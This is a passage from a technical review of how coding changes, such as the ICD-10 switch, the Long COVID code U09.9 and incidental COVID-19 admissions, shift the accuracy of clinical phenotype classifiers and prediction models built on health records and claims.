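| WHO chapters | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HHS-HCC | 127 | 20 (15.7%) | 30 (23.6%) | 12 (9.4%) |
| AHRQ-CCS | 282 | 46 (16.3%) | 61 (21.6%) | 28 (9.9%) |

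The chapters were stable, which suggests that doctors were recording about as much illness as before. The large changes came mostly from moves between categories within a chapter. For example, under ICD-9 a doctor could code diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and HHS-HCC would not necessarily count the patient as having a complication. ICD-10 has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which HHS-HCC counts as a complication. The HHS-HCC category for diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4%, or about 25 people per 10,000, while diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%, or about 22 per 10,000. A classifier for diabetes of any kind would have flagged about as many people as before, but one for complicated diabetes would have flagged nearly twice as many. Neither of the diabetes categories in AHRQ-CCS changed much.

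Choosing a different grouping system does not solve the problem, because each had its own abrupt changes. HHS-HCC dropped breech presentation and previous caesarean delivery from its category of completed pregnancies with complications, and that category fell by 54.5%. Most AHRQ-CCS pregnancy categories stayed steady, but "other complications of birth" fell by 58.8% and "other complications of pregnancy" rose by 66.6%.

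These figures measure how often a category appears, not whether the codes are accurate. Ellis and colleagues had no charts to check the codes against, and their claims came from employers' plans, which seldom pay more for sicker patients. Coding may have changed differently in Medicare or in hospital records. A straight-line model can also mistake a gradual change in trend for a sudden one, but a gradual change can't explain a jump of 50% or 100% in a single month.

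### Psychosis and the search terms in record software

With electronic health records, researchers can sometimes explain changes that they could not explain from claims, because they can look at the screens on which doctors pick a diagnosis. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) followed eight groups of mental health diagnoses in ten US health systems with over 8 million members, for a year before and a year after the switch. Seven groups, including depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, stayed level or changed gradually. The eighth, psychosis other than schizophrenia, fell abruptly from 48 to 33 people per 100,000 a month.

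The fall in this group ranged from about 30% at some sites to about 60% at others, and it was largest among people aged 65 or older. A fault in the official mapping would not explain these differences. The mapping also looked simple, since the group's main code, 298.9 for unspecified psychosis, had an obvious successor in F29.

Doctors usually type a phrase rather than a code, and the record software offers matching diagnoses. At a site with a large fall, Stewart and colleagues found 31 phrases linked to 298.9. Eleven contained the word "psychosis", but eleven others contained "confusion" and five contained "dementia". After the switch, only 16 of the 31 led to F29. The phrases about confusion and dementia led to other codes, such as R41.0 for disorientation, or to none. At a site with a smaller fall, 13 of the 14 phrases contained "psychosis".

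The ICD-10 records may well be more accurate. Stewart and colleagues had earlier found that the notes for many first diagnoses of psychosis under ICD-9 recorded no psychotic symptoms, especially for older people in general medical clinics. If the patients who no longer received psychosis codes were confused rather than psychotic, the PPV of those codes rose while the apparent prevalence of psychosis fell. The group did not review charts for this study, so they could not confirm that explanation. Either way, a model that had learned to use 298.9 as a sign of confusion in old age would have lost that sign.

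The mix of codes used within the group also changed. Uses of the unspecified code fell from 39,628 under ICD-9 to 20,763 under ICD-10, while uses of the code for delusional disorder rose from 5,448 to 10,035. Doctors may have become more specific, or the software may have offered them a more specific option, but it is hard to tell which from the codes alone.

Results for the same conditions differ between other data sources. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of Medicare hospital stays in which psychoses rose by 10.9% at the switch and cardiac arrhythmias fell by 8.9%. *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016* found similar rates for most conditions among patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but unexplained falls in mental health and substance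 use disorders. These results need not conflict, because the definitions and patients differ, but a correction factor for psychosis from one health system could make the figures less accurate in another.

### Phecodes and patients seen under both systems

Geneticists have their own system for grouping diagnosis codes into categories called phecodes. Each phecode combines the codes for one disease or trait. For example, three codes for depression became one phecode. This grouping lets researchers test a genetic variant against hundreds of phenotypes at once. The first version had 733 phecodes, and by 2019 there were 1,866, covering 15,558 ICD-9-CM codes.

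In *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*, Wu, Gifford and colleagues (2019) extended the phecode system to the new codes. They matched 515 codes by their descriptions and linked most of the rest through an equivalent ICD-9 code, using the GEMs and other medical vocabularies. Their map covered 94.4% of the distinct codes used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and 89.7% of all code entries there. Most of the frequently used codes that the map left out described things such as car accidents, which are of little interest to geneticists.

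Wu and colleagues then tested whether the map found the same patients again. They took 357,728 Vanderbilt patients who had at least one code in each of two 18-month periods, January 2014 to June 2015 and January 2016 to June 2017. They counted how many patients with a disease in the first period also had it in the second.

| Phenotype | Patients in the ICD-9 period | Found again in the ICD-10 period |
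|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 65,216 | 75.9% |
| High blood lipids | 51,187 | 70.7% |
| Type 1 diabetes | 5,782 | 76.3% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 25,077 | 76.0% |
| Intestinal infection | 3,410 | 8.0% |

The infection served as a check because few people should have one in both periods. But hypertension and diabetes seldom go away, so the quarter of patients missing from the second period needs an explanation. Two of the researchers read the records of 30 missing patients, ten for each of three diseases. None of the 30 had a relevant ICD-10 code in the second period, so the map was not the reason they were missing. Some had received the code just outside the period. Others had rarely visited the hospital or had seen only specialists, such as a patient with hypertension who saw only a neurologist.

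Even with no errors found among 30 patients, the map could still have caused up to about 10% of the losses, at 95% confidence. That would be 2% to 3% of all patients with one of these diseases, which is small compared with the jumps in the claims data. The test's larger weakness is that it followed only people who already had the disease, so it could not have shown whether the map wrongly labelled healthy patients as diabetic. Wu and colleagues also did not compare two periods that both used ICD-9, which would have shown how many patients drop out when the codes stay the same.

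A genetic comparison gives some evidence that the ICD-10 map did not produce many false positives. In 13,900 adults, a variant known to raise the risk of heart disease had an odds ratio of 1.60 for coronary atherosclerosis under both the ICD-9 and ICD-10 maps. Many wrongly labelled patients would have pulled the ICD-10 odds ratio towards 1. For chronic ischaemic heart disease, the other known association, the odds ratio was 1.56 under ICD-9 and 1.47 under ICD-10, a difference well within the margin of error.

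### A neural network trained on data up to 2013

Prediction models use many codes at once, so small changes in each can add up. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) used insurance claims rather than electronic health records, for about 1.2 million people with coronary artery disease. Their models predicted whether a patient would develop heart failure or have a stroke, from the diagnosis codes recorded up to 90, 180 or 360 days before. They matched each patient who developed the condition with a similar one who did not.

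Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on patients whose prediction date fell before the end of 2013 and then measured its AUROC for each later month. The AUROC declined slowly for almost two years and then dropped sharply between October and December 2015, even though they had already translated every ICD-9 code with the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) and kept only the first three characters of each code, which removes most of the detail new to ICD-10. Some of the shortened codes still became about twice as common after the switch.

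The timing suggests that the new codes were responsible, but a patient with a prediction date in October 2015 had at most one month of ICD-10 codes in their history. The network read the whole history, which had to include more than ten visits. Either the latest codes had a very strong influence on the prediction, or the sample changed in some other way at the same time. The data ended in 2017, which also limited how many later patients had enough follow-up to be included.

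As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose to reweight the old patients so that, taken together, they resemble the new ones. They use patients from October to December 2015 as the target and give each old patient i a weight wᵢ. They choose the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

α × (mismatch in code frequencies) + β × (mismatch in patient histories) + (Σwᵢ − N)²

The mismatch in code frequencies is the average, over all codes, of the squared difference between a code's share of all codes in the weighted old data and its share in the new data. For the mismatch in histories, a second network compresses each patient's sequence of visits into a short list of numbers, and the method compares the averages of those numbers in the two groups. The last term keeps the total weight close to the number of old patients, N, and the constants α and β set the balance among the terms. A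 prediction model then trains on the old patients, and mistakes on patients with larger weights count for more. The weights do not depend on the new patients' outcomes, so a hospital could calculate them within months of a switch.

Lee and colleagues tried this with six types of network on patients from 2016 onwards. The area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing would give 0.5 here, rose for every network, but only by between 0.002 and 0.020. For predicting heart failure a year ahead, a network called Dipole improved from 0.591 to 0.597. Lee and colleagues also report a gain of about 17% in AUROC from training on years of reweighted old data instead of three months of new data. Most of that gain probably comes from having far more patients.

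The small gains make sense because reweighting corrects covariate shift but not concept shift. If a code has become more common because doctors now use it for other patients, the method gives more weight to patients in the older data who had the code in its old sense. The code's weighted frequency will then match the new data, but its link to the outcome may still be wrong.

### Two groups of years in intensive care records

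Lee and colleagues needed outcomes to detect the drop. Fernández-Narro and colleagues asked whether comparing the data alone could have given a warning. They used MIMIC-IV, a public research database of patients from Beth Israel Deaconess, with 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019. The inputs were age, sex, ethnic group and the diagnosis and procedure codes for each admission, which they had grouped into broad chapters common to both ICD versions.

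Their method, the information-geometric temporal projection, turns each year into a point on a map:

1. Compress the inputs for each admission into three numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible.
2. For each year, estimate how the admissions are distributed over those three numbers.
3. Measure how different the distributions are for every pair of years.
4. Place the years as points in two or three dimensions so that the distances between points match those differences as closely as possible.
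5. Use a clustering algorithm to group the points.

Sáez, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues (2020) published the software and explained how to read the map in *EHRtemporalVariability*. A steady trend appears as a line of points, a sudden change as a gap, and a seasonal pattern as a loop when each point is a month.

In MIMIC-IV, the years formed two clusters, 2008 to 2014 and 2015 to 2019. Fernández-Narro and colleagues also mapped the years by model performance. They trained a separate mortality model on each year, tested it on all the others, and placed two years close together if the models performed similarly on them. When they measured the performance of random forest models by sensitivity, the clusters were 2008 to 2013 and 2014 to 2019. Models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch to ICD-10. The death rate stayed stable, which rules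 out prior shift as the cause.

The two sets of clusters differ only in where they put 2014. Fisher's exact test, which measures how likely such a match would be by chance, gave a P value of 0.02, and the P values for nearly all the other performance measures were also below 0.05. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the test treats the 12 years as independent, whereas neighbouring years usually resemble each other. Also, any other one-time change around 2014 or 2015, such as a new admissions policy, would have matched the clusters equally well.

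The uncertain dates make this worse, because anonymisation can move an admission by a year, so the break could have occurred anywhere within about three years. The way the researchers assigned years may also have made the break look sharper than it was, but they reached the same main conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups. The three compressed numbers captured only 15% of the variation in the data, although another compression method produced the same two groups of years.

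Chapters changed a lot in these records, whereas Ellis and colleagues found no large change in chapters. Procedure codes may explain part of the difference. Ellis and colleagues studied only diagnoses, while the intensive care data included procedures, for which the number of codes grew almost nineteenfold. Most of the old procedure chapters corresponded to a single new one, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues had to divide into 13 parts. Several of the chapters that changed most, including "imaging" and "other procedures", were procedure chapters. Procedures do not explain all of the difference, because two common diagnosis chapters, for circulatory and for hormonal and metabolic diseases, also became less frequent.

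The projection can show when data changed, but not why. Sáez and colleagues applied it to the records of 12,000 children with autism in Boston and found major breaks in October 2015 and October 1998. The earlier break coincided with a yearly update of ICD-9, but the documented changes in that update did not match the changes in the data, and the cause of the break remains unknown.

### What better mapping can repair

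For a patient who receives one code, the chance that a disease ends up in the right category is

P(category | disease) = Σ P(code | disease) × m(code),

where the sum runs over all codes, and m is 1 if the mapping puts the code in the category and 0 if it does not. An analyst controls m. Doctors, coders and record software determine P(code | disease), and no mapping can change what they chose.

The problem with non-STEMI heart attacks was in m, and anyone using HHS-HCC could have fixed it by moving a few codes. Missing codes are also fairly easy to repair, though it helps to translate in both directions, because the file that translates from ICD-9 leaves out some ICD-10 codes. *Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US Across the Transition* did this for life-threatening complications of childbirth, adding 83 ICD-10 codes to the official definition and removing 16. It also tracked deaths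 in hospital, which do not depend on diagnosis codes, to check whether the trend was real. Such repairs are only possible when there is an older code to translate from, and new diseases such as Long COVID have none.

Wu and colleagues cite a test of translations from ICD-9 to another vocabulary. Automatic mappings put up to 10% of patients in the wrong group, compared with less than 0.5% for mappings designed by experts.

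The problem with the psychosis codes was in P(code | disease). An analyst could recover the lost patients by adding R41.0, disorientation, to the list, but this would also bring in every other disoriented patient. The phrase the doctor typed distinguished the two groups, but the code does not preserve that distinction.

Coders' choices also kept changing after the switch. Ellis and colleagues found that coders rarely used some of the new codes until 2017, including those for drug-induced diabetes and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The rate of diabetes with acute complications barely changed in October 2015, then rose by 24% relative to its old trend over the next 26 months. A hospital that checked its classifiers only at the end of 2015 would have missed these changes.

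Part of the delay came from coders' lack of practice with the new codes. Kusnoor and colleagues cite an analysis in which coding a hospital record took an average of 43.7 minutes in October 2015 and 37.5 minutes by July 2016. There is less evidence on accuracy, and most of it is coders' reports on their own work. *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time after the introduction of ICD-10* found that coding in Switzerland was slightly better in 2003 than in 1999, possibly because hospitals had begun to use professional coders and to follow the standards more closely.

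Only chart review of records from both periods can show whether a classifier became less accurate. The few studies that have done this, some from outside the United States, give mixed results. *ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction* found very similar sensitivity and PPV under the two systems for nine conditions in heart attack patients. In people with coronary heart disease, *Concordance between administrative health data and medical records for diabetes status* found that the codes from a single admission identified 91.1% of diabetics in an ICD-9 sample and 81.5% in an ICD-10 sample. The samples came from different periods, so the new codes may not have caused the drop. Including ten years of earlier admissions raised the ICD-10 figure to 89.6%, because diabetes that is not coded at one admission has often been coded at another.

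Apart from the rheumatoid arthritis study, the closest test of a phenotype classifier across the US switch is for postpartum depression. *Identification of Postpartum Depression in Electronic Health Records* compared a rule based on diagnosis codes or prescriptions with the charts of 400 women at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, half from 2012–2014 and half from 2017–2019. Sensitivity was 98.6% in the earlier period and 97.9% in the later one, and PPV was 94.0% and 93.3%. Nearly three quarters of the women in the sample had the condition, so PPV would be lower among all new mothers, but this share was the same in both periods, so the two PPVs are comparable. Diagnosis codes alone identified only 65% of the cases. Prescriptions identified most of the rest, and the switch to ICD-10 did not affect how the hospital recorded drugs.

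## Long COVID before and after it had a diagnosis code

Long COVID is a condition in which symptoms such as fatigue, breathlessness and poor concentration persist, or first appear, weeks or months after infection with SARS-CoV-2. Patients were describing it by the spring of 2020, but US doctors had no specific code for it until 1 October 2021. Analysts had no older code to map to the new one, and health agencies disagreed about the definition while doctors were learning to use the code.

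### Why earlier infections can carry the code

*Deaths related to post-COVID in Italy* dates the World Health Organization's code U09.9, for post-COVID conditions, to September 2020. The United States adopted it a year later. Until then the CDC recommended B94.8, a general code for the after-effects of infectious diseases. Pfaff, Madlock-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Coding long COVID*, traced both codes in a national database of health records. Doctors rarely used B94.8 before the pandemic, used it more from the spring of 2020, and largely switched to U09.9 once it became available.

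A classifier that uses only U09.9 therefore misses many early diagnoses. Castro, Gainer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID*, compared the codes with self-reported symptoms from 1,501 volunteers. U09.9 identified 15% of the people with severe long COVID. Adding B94.8 raised that to 34%, and PPV hardly changed (64% and 67%).

U09.9 describes a patient's present condition after a past infection, so a doctor could enter it in late 2021 for someone infected a year earlier. Because of this practice, which researchers call back-coding, the date of infection is a poor guide to whether a patient could have received the code. Record software may also let staff give a diagnosis an earlier onset date, which would explain why some U09.9 entries carry dates from before the code existed.

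Of the 33,782 patients with a U09.9 code whom Pfaff and colleagues studied, 37.2% had no recorded infection date, probably because they had tested at home, at a pharmacy or in another health system. A classifier that considers only patients with a recorded infection cannot find them.

### How the LATCH classifier works

Hong, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Label efficient phenotyping for Long COVID using electronic health records*, trained a classifier called LATCH on records from the Veterans Health Administration. They report 593,283 patients with a first recorded infection between March 2020 and September 2022, although the groups in their table add up to 597,283. They divided the patients at 1 September 2021, a month before the U09.9 code was introduced, because long COVID takes about a month to become apparent. Of the patients infected before that date, 2.73% had the code in their records,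 compared with 4.63% of those infected later.

The reference standard came from a chart review in *Characterization of Post–COVID-19 Definitions and Clinical Coding Practices* (Maripuri, Dey and colleagues, 2024). Clinicians read each patient's notes from the year before infection to at least six months after it, looking for new, lasting symptoms. LATCH used 474 of the veterans' charts, 332 from patients with the code and 142 from those without it.

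That is too few charts to train a model with hundreds of inputs. Hong and colleagues therefore used the code itself as a noisy label, meaning one that is often wrong but available for every patient. The method has these steps:

1. For each patient, count the diagnoses that first appeared after the infection and the long COVID terms in the notes, and count the months in which each appeared.
2. Train models made of many small decision trees to predict from these counts whether the patient has U09.9. This stage uses no chart review. Each period has its own models, with hospital patients and outpatients kept apart.
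3. Give each patient the probability from the matching model, and fit a logistic regression to the chart-review labels.

The final regression has the form

log-odds of long COVID = a + b × period + c × tree-model probability + d × log(number of U09.9 codes).

The first training stage uses a poor label to search a large set of inputs. The second stage estimates only four numbers, so a few hundred good labels are enough.

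The table shows the results when a single lasting symptom was enough for a diagnosis. The F-score is 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV), which is low if either sensitivity or PPV is low.

| Infection | Method | Sensitivity | PPV | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2021 | U09.9 at least once | 9.1% | 64.7% | 15.9% |
| Before September 2021 | Tree models alone | 39.5% | 60.7% | 47.8% |
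| Before September 2021 | LATCH | 67.7% | 82.8% | 75.4% |
| From September 2021 | U09.9 at least once | 14.9% | 44.9% | 22.3% |
| From September 2021 | LATCH | 57.0% | 75.8% | 65.1% |

In the first period, requiring the code at least twice raised its PPV to about 83%, but this rule identified fewer than 5% of cases.

LATCH's F-score fell from 75.4% in the first period to 65.1% in the second. Hong and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a tenth of the charts for testing, so LATCH had trained on patients from both periods. The later cases were harder to identify even with similar cases in the training data. The fall therefore does not measure how a classifier's performance changes as its training data become outdated. A classifier trained only on the first period might have done worse, but the study did not test this.

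Hong and colleagues tested LATCH externally on 178 charts from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Notes were not available there, so they used a version that relied on structured data alone. It had a sensitivity of 56.9% and a PPV of 48.0%, compared with 10.5% and 38.3% for the diagnosis code. Because there were so few charts, they did not analyze the two periods separately, so the test shows how well LATCH transfers to another health system but not whether its performance changed over time.

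### Why PPV fell as use of the code rose

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how common long COVID was in each period:

prevalence = share of patients with the code × PPV / sensitivity.

This gives 19% for the first period and 14% for the second. The other counts follow from it.

| Per 1,000 infected veterans | Before September 2021 | From September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Long COVID, with the code | 18 | 21 |
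| No long COVID, with the code | 10 | 26 |
| Long COVID, without the code | 176 | 119 |

Doctors gave the code to slightly more true cases and to more than twice as many other patients, which raised the false positive rate from 1.2% to 3.0%. Either the change in prevalence (prior shift) or the change in coding habits would have lowered PPV from 65% to about 55% on its own, so on these figures the two contributed about equally.

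The prevalence estimate depends on only 142 patients without the code, so the difference between 19% and 14% could be due to chance. The fall in PPV is more certain. Under a stricter definition of long COVID, Maripuri and colleagues confirmed 50 of 112 coded patients from the first period (44.6%) and 53 of 233 from the second (22.7%).

They attribute the higher PPV in the first period to back-coding. Someone infected in January 2021 could receive the code only if the illness was still causing symptoms, or a doctor still had it in mind, nine months later. Coded cases therefore tended to be long and obvious. The delay also explains the low sensitivity, since many people had recovered before the code existed.

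For later infections, doctors could use the code within weeks. In a national cohort cited by Maripuri and colleagues, half of the patients with a known infection received it within 56 days. Maripuri and colleagues' own chart review, however, required symptoms lasting at least 60 days. If a doctor correctly recorded that a patient was still ill at five weeks, and the patient recovered at seven, the reviewers would count the code as wrong.

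Coding habits also differed between places. Of the Veterans Health Administration patients with the code, 28.4% were in one region and 2.4% in another, though these shares are not adjusted for region size. In Pittsburgh, the share of infected patients given the code fell from about 3% to 2.45% between the two periods.

The effect of the virus variant is hard to separate from these changes. *Acute and Postacute COVID-19 Outcomes Among Immunologically Naive Adults* found lingering symptoms in 48% of people infected while the Delta variant was dominant and 21% of those infected during the Omicron wave, but the Delta group had only 27 people. *Post-covid medical complaints following infection with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron vs Delta variants* found no difference between the variants in primary care visits for any of the complaints it examined. Both results could be correct if many people with symptoms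 never made the doctor's visits that a phenotype classifier depends on.

Among the veterans, 6.0% of patients with Delta infections had the code, compared with 4.2% for Omicron and 2.6% for the earlier Alpha variant. Delta patients may have had more long COVID, but they were also the ones who had recently been ill when the code was introduced. The chart review included only infections through December 2021, so Omicron could have affected the measured PPV only through patients infected that month. Most of LATCH's second-period patients caught Omicron, many of them in 2022, and no one checked the classifier against charts from that year.

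Castro and colleagues trained their own classifier and compared its accuracy before and during Omicron. Severe long COVID affected 47% of the volunteers infected before December 2021 and 15% of those infected later. Differences in who volunteered and longer follow-up of the earlier group may explain some of that gap. The classifier's AUROC was 0.75 for the earlier infections and 0.80 for the later ones, with overlapping confidence intervals. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.70 for the earlier infections and 0.43 for the later ones. This measure depends on PPV, so it falls when a disease becomes rarer.

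### When the noisy label changes meaning

A label can be wrong most of the time and still be useful for training. Suppose that a doctor's decision to enter the code depends only on whether the patient has long COVID. If s is the code's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, then

P(code | record) = f + (s − f) × P(long COVID | record).

With the estimates above, this is 0.012 + 0.079 × P(long COVID | record) in the first period and 0.030 + 0.119 × P(long COVID | record) in the second. In both periods, patients who are more likely to have the disease are also more likely to have the code, so a model that predicts the code ranks patients in the right order. This helps explain how the tree models could find 39.5% of cases when their training label marked only 9.1%. A change in s or f alters the probabilities but not the ranking, and a small set of new chart labels is enough to correct the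 probabilities.

The ranking itself goes wrong when doctors' decision to assign the code depends on other things in the record. For example, patients with breathlessness and patients with memory problems might each have a 20% chance of long COVID, but doctors might give the code to 30% of the true cases with breathlessness and only 5% of those with memory problems. Ignoring false positives, the tree models would learn probabilities of 6% and 1%. The final regression could not correct this ranking because its only input is the combined probability. If a new clinic for memory problems then led doctors to code those cases more often than cases with breathlessness, retrained tree models would reverse the ranking, although the disease had not changed.

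Pfaff and colleagues found signs that doctors used U09.9 unevenly. Women made up 66.9% of patients with the code but 55.6% of all infected patients at the same sites. White patients made up 71.8% and 61.1%, respectively. Patients with the code were also more likely to live in areas with little poverty. Long COVID may be more common in some of these groups, but access to care and doctors' willingness to make the diagnosis probably also affect who receives the code.

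LATCH deals with some of this by training separate tree models for each period, but in its final regression the period term only adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, much as the correction for prior shift does. The weight on the number of U09.9 codes, d, is the same in both periods, although the code became weaker evidence, multiplying the odds of long COVID by about 7.6 in the first period and 5.0 in the second by the estimates above. Hong and colleagues could have given the code a separate weight in each period, but they would have had fewer charts to estimate each one.

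A hospital that kept the first-period version would treat a code entered five weeks after infection as if the patient were still ill nine months later. Retraining the tree models on recent codes would fit them to doctors' current coding habits, including the mistaken ones. Only new chart reviews could show whether the classifier still identified the disease.

Many models have no such check. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Electronic Health Record Systems* describes training models on patients with the long COVID code, U09.9, which is attractive when there is no formal case definition. *Predictive models of long COVID* used U09.9 alone to define the disease. If developers test such a model against later U09.9 codes, its accuracy can look stable even as both the model and the code become worse at identifying the disease.

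### How the definition changes the measured accuracy

The chart reviewers applied two versions of the WHO definition. The looser one required one of 11 core symptoms, such as fatigue or loss of smell, to last at least 60 days. The stricter one also required a second symptom, either another core symptom or one from a broader list, to last that long. The table shows the PPV of U09.9 that Hong and colleagues reported under the looser version and that Maripuri and colleagues reported under the stricter one.

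| Definition | Infected before September 2021 | Infected from September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting symptom | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| Two lasting symptoms | 44.6% | 22.7% |

Changing the definition lowers PPV by about as much as moving from the first period to the second. If one team had checked the code on early infections with the looser definition, and another had checked it on later infections with the stricter one, their results would show PPV falling from 65% to 23%. About half of that fall would come from the change in definition.

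Everyone who meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. The table therefore implies that, among coded patients who met the looser definition, the share who also met the stricter one fell from about 69% in the first period to about 51% in the second. It seems that either later patients had fewer lasting symptoms or doctors recorded fewer of them. Because this share fell, a study that used the stricter definition throughout would find a steeper relative decline in PPV than one that used the looser definition.

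A stricter definition usually raises sensitivity, because it leaves out mild cases that doctors seldom code. Castro and colleagues defined long COVID by a symptom score and tested the codes U09.9 and B94.8 together against two cutoffs in the same patients. When only severe cases counted, with a score of at least 11, the codes had a sensitivity of 34% and a PPV of 67%. When any positive score counted, sensitivity was 19% and PPV was 91%. Castro and colleagues note that researchers are still refining the score, so their classifier will need further changes as well.

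Other studies have defined long COVID differently. *Healthcare Resource Utilization (HCRU) and Direct Medical Costs Associated with Long COVID*, a literature review, found that some studies required symptoms to last at least four weeks and others at least twelve. Those that relied on codes used B94.8, U09.9 or U07.1, the code for COVID-19 itself.

Chart reviewers can also differ in how they apply the same definition. Two reviewers divided about 500 of the veterans' charts between them and agreed on 80% of those they both read, but they both read only 1%, or roughly five patients' charts. The reviewers also depended on what doctors had written. Most long COVID clinics used a standard form that lists symptoms, so opening a clinic could increase the number of confirmed cases without any change in patients' health.

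### Admissions for COVID-19 and incidental infections

Acute COVID-19 had a good laboratory test, but the meaning of a positive result in a hospital record changed as well. Hospitals tested many patients who had come in for other reasons, such as childbirth or a broken leg. *Distinguishing Admissions Specifically for COVID-19 From Incidental SARS-CoV-2 Admissions* (Klann, Strasser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the charts of 1,123 patients who tested positive around the time of admission to four US health systems between March 2020 and August 2021. COVID-19 was the reason for 68% of the admissions, 26% were incidental, and 6% were uncertain. The incidental share ranged from 0% to 75% over time.

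If a classifier counts every admission with a positive test as a COVID-19 admission, its PPV is the share of those admissions that were for COVID-19. In the worst period that share was at most 25%, even though the test was as accurate as before. Klann and colleagues attribute part of the low PPV to the return of planned surgery in 2021, which brought in more patients without symptoms.

They looked for combinations of laboratory tests, drugs and diagnoses that could filter out the incidental cases. The best combinations at each site had a sensitivity of 62% to 75% and a specificity of 79% to 99%. They chose not to select combinations by PPV because it would have varied during the pandemic. For example, a filter with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a PPV of 95% if a quarter of admissions were incidental and 70% if three quarters were. They chose and tested the combinations on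 the same charts, so the filters would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

Incidental cases also affect LATCH, which classifies anyone admitted within a week before or two weeks after a first recorded infection as a hospital patient. As incidental admissions became more common, this group would have included more people with mild COVID-19.

The accuracy of COVID-19 codes also depended on where patients received care. *Accuracy of COVID-19–Like Illness Diagnoses in Electronic Health Record Data* (Rao, Bozio and colleagues, 2023) compared the codes with laboratory tests in four health systems up to March 2021. The codes had a sensitivity of 91.6% for hospital stays but only 32.8% for visits to emergency departments and urgent care clinics. If hospital stays fell from half of all cases to a fifth, overall sensitivity would drop from 62% to 45% with no change in how doctors coded.

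### Codes for other respiratory viruses

COVID-19 also made the codes for other infections less reliable. *Computable phenotypes to identify respiratory viral infections in the All of Us* (Waxse, Bustos Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) used records from 265,222 volunteers in All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research programme. The study grouped codes, laboratory results and antiviral prescriptions into episodes of illness lasting up to 90 days, and used laboratory tests as the reference standard for eight kinds of virus. The sensitivity of a single code ranged from 8.3% for parainfluenza to 66.8% for influenza.

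In the winter of 2020 to 2021, most of the usual viruses almost disappeared, but some patients still received an influenza code. Waxse and colleagues suspect that doctors were recording a concern about influenza rather than a confirmed infection. With so few true cases, even a small number of these codes can lower PPV sharply. Over the whole study, a rule that accepted any influenza code or antiviral prescription had a PPV of 65.8% and a sensitivity of 76.0%. Requiring two codes, or one code plus a prescription, raised PPV to 79.8% but lowered sensitivity to 47.7%.

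For the common coronaviruses, which usually cause colds, requiring a second code lowered PPV from 79.5% to 71.8%, although a second code normally makes a diagnosis more certain. Early in 2020, doctors had begun to use these codes for suspected COVID-19, which had no code of its own until 1 April. The number of codes rose above all earlier peaks, while tests for the common coronaviruses found no matching infections. Excluding the codes entered after 1 February 2020 brought PPV back in line with most of the other viruses, where it was about 90% or higher. The misuse became less common once doctors had a specific code for COVID-19, but continued to some extent until the data ended in July 2022.

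## A scan of 242 health outcomes in insurance claims, 2015 to 2020

Researchers studied the ICD-10 switch and long COVID because they already suspected problems there, so those cases show how a model can fail but not how often ordinary models do. To estimate how often, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) tested 242 outcomes for harmful change from one year to the next in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*.

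The study used insurance claims rather than electronic health records, and each of its models estimated the chance that an outcome would appear in a patient's claims within the next three months. The outcomes, all common, were 100 first diagnoses (such as acute bronchitis or type 2 diabetes), 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. The inputs were more than 15,000 features, mostly yes-or-no facts about the patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory results and specialist visits in the previous 30 days. More than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, contributed an average of 34 monthly samples each.

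None of these models was in clinical use, unlike the risk score that the Department of Veterans Affairs used in the same years. Each outcome was an entry in the claims, and nobody reviewed charts, so a change in coding could make a correct prediction about a patient count as an error. As with other prediction studies, the rates do not apply directly to phenotype classifiers, but the causes, such as changes in laboratory codes, visits and billing rules, can affect both prediction models and classifiers.

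### Comparing last year's model with a new one

The obvious way to look for decay is to compare a model's accuracy this year with its accuracy last year. Ji and colleagues instead trained a new model on the current year and tested both models on current patients. By their definition, change matters if

AUROC(new model, current data) − AUROC(old model, current data) > 0.

A model's own past score can mislead because some years are harder to predict than others. The fall in an old model's AUROC has two parts:

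fall = (old model in the old year − new model in the new year) + (new model in the new year − old model in the new year).

The first bracket measures how much harder the outcome is to predict in the new year, even for a model trained on that year's data. The second measures how much of the lost performance retraining would recover. For example, the 2019 model for headaches had an AUROC of 0.638 in 2019 and 0.616 in 2020, a fall of 0.022. A model trained on 2020 data reached 0.634. Retraining would therefore recover 0.018, and the other 0.004 was lost because headaches were slightly harder to predict in 2020.

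The two parts can also have opposite signs. The 2019 model for colonoscopies had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, so its AUROC alone gave no cause for concern, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still. Conversely, the 2017 model for high prothrombin time, a laboratory sign of slow blood clotting, had a lower AUROC in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did about as badly.

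Ji and colleagues ran both comparisons on every outcome. Comparing models with their own past scores flagged 72 cases. The comparison with a new model confirmed only 37 of these and flagged 61 others.

The disagreements count as errors only if the aim is to decide when to retrain. A hospital whose model has become less accurate has a problem even if no better model exists, and it may have to stop using the model. Comparing a model with its past scores also gives an earlier warning, because it doesn't require enough new data to train a second model.

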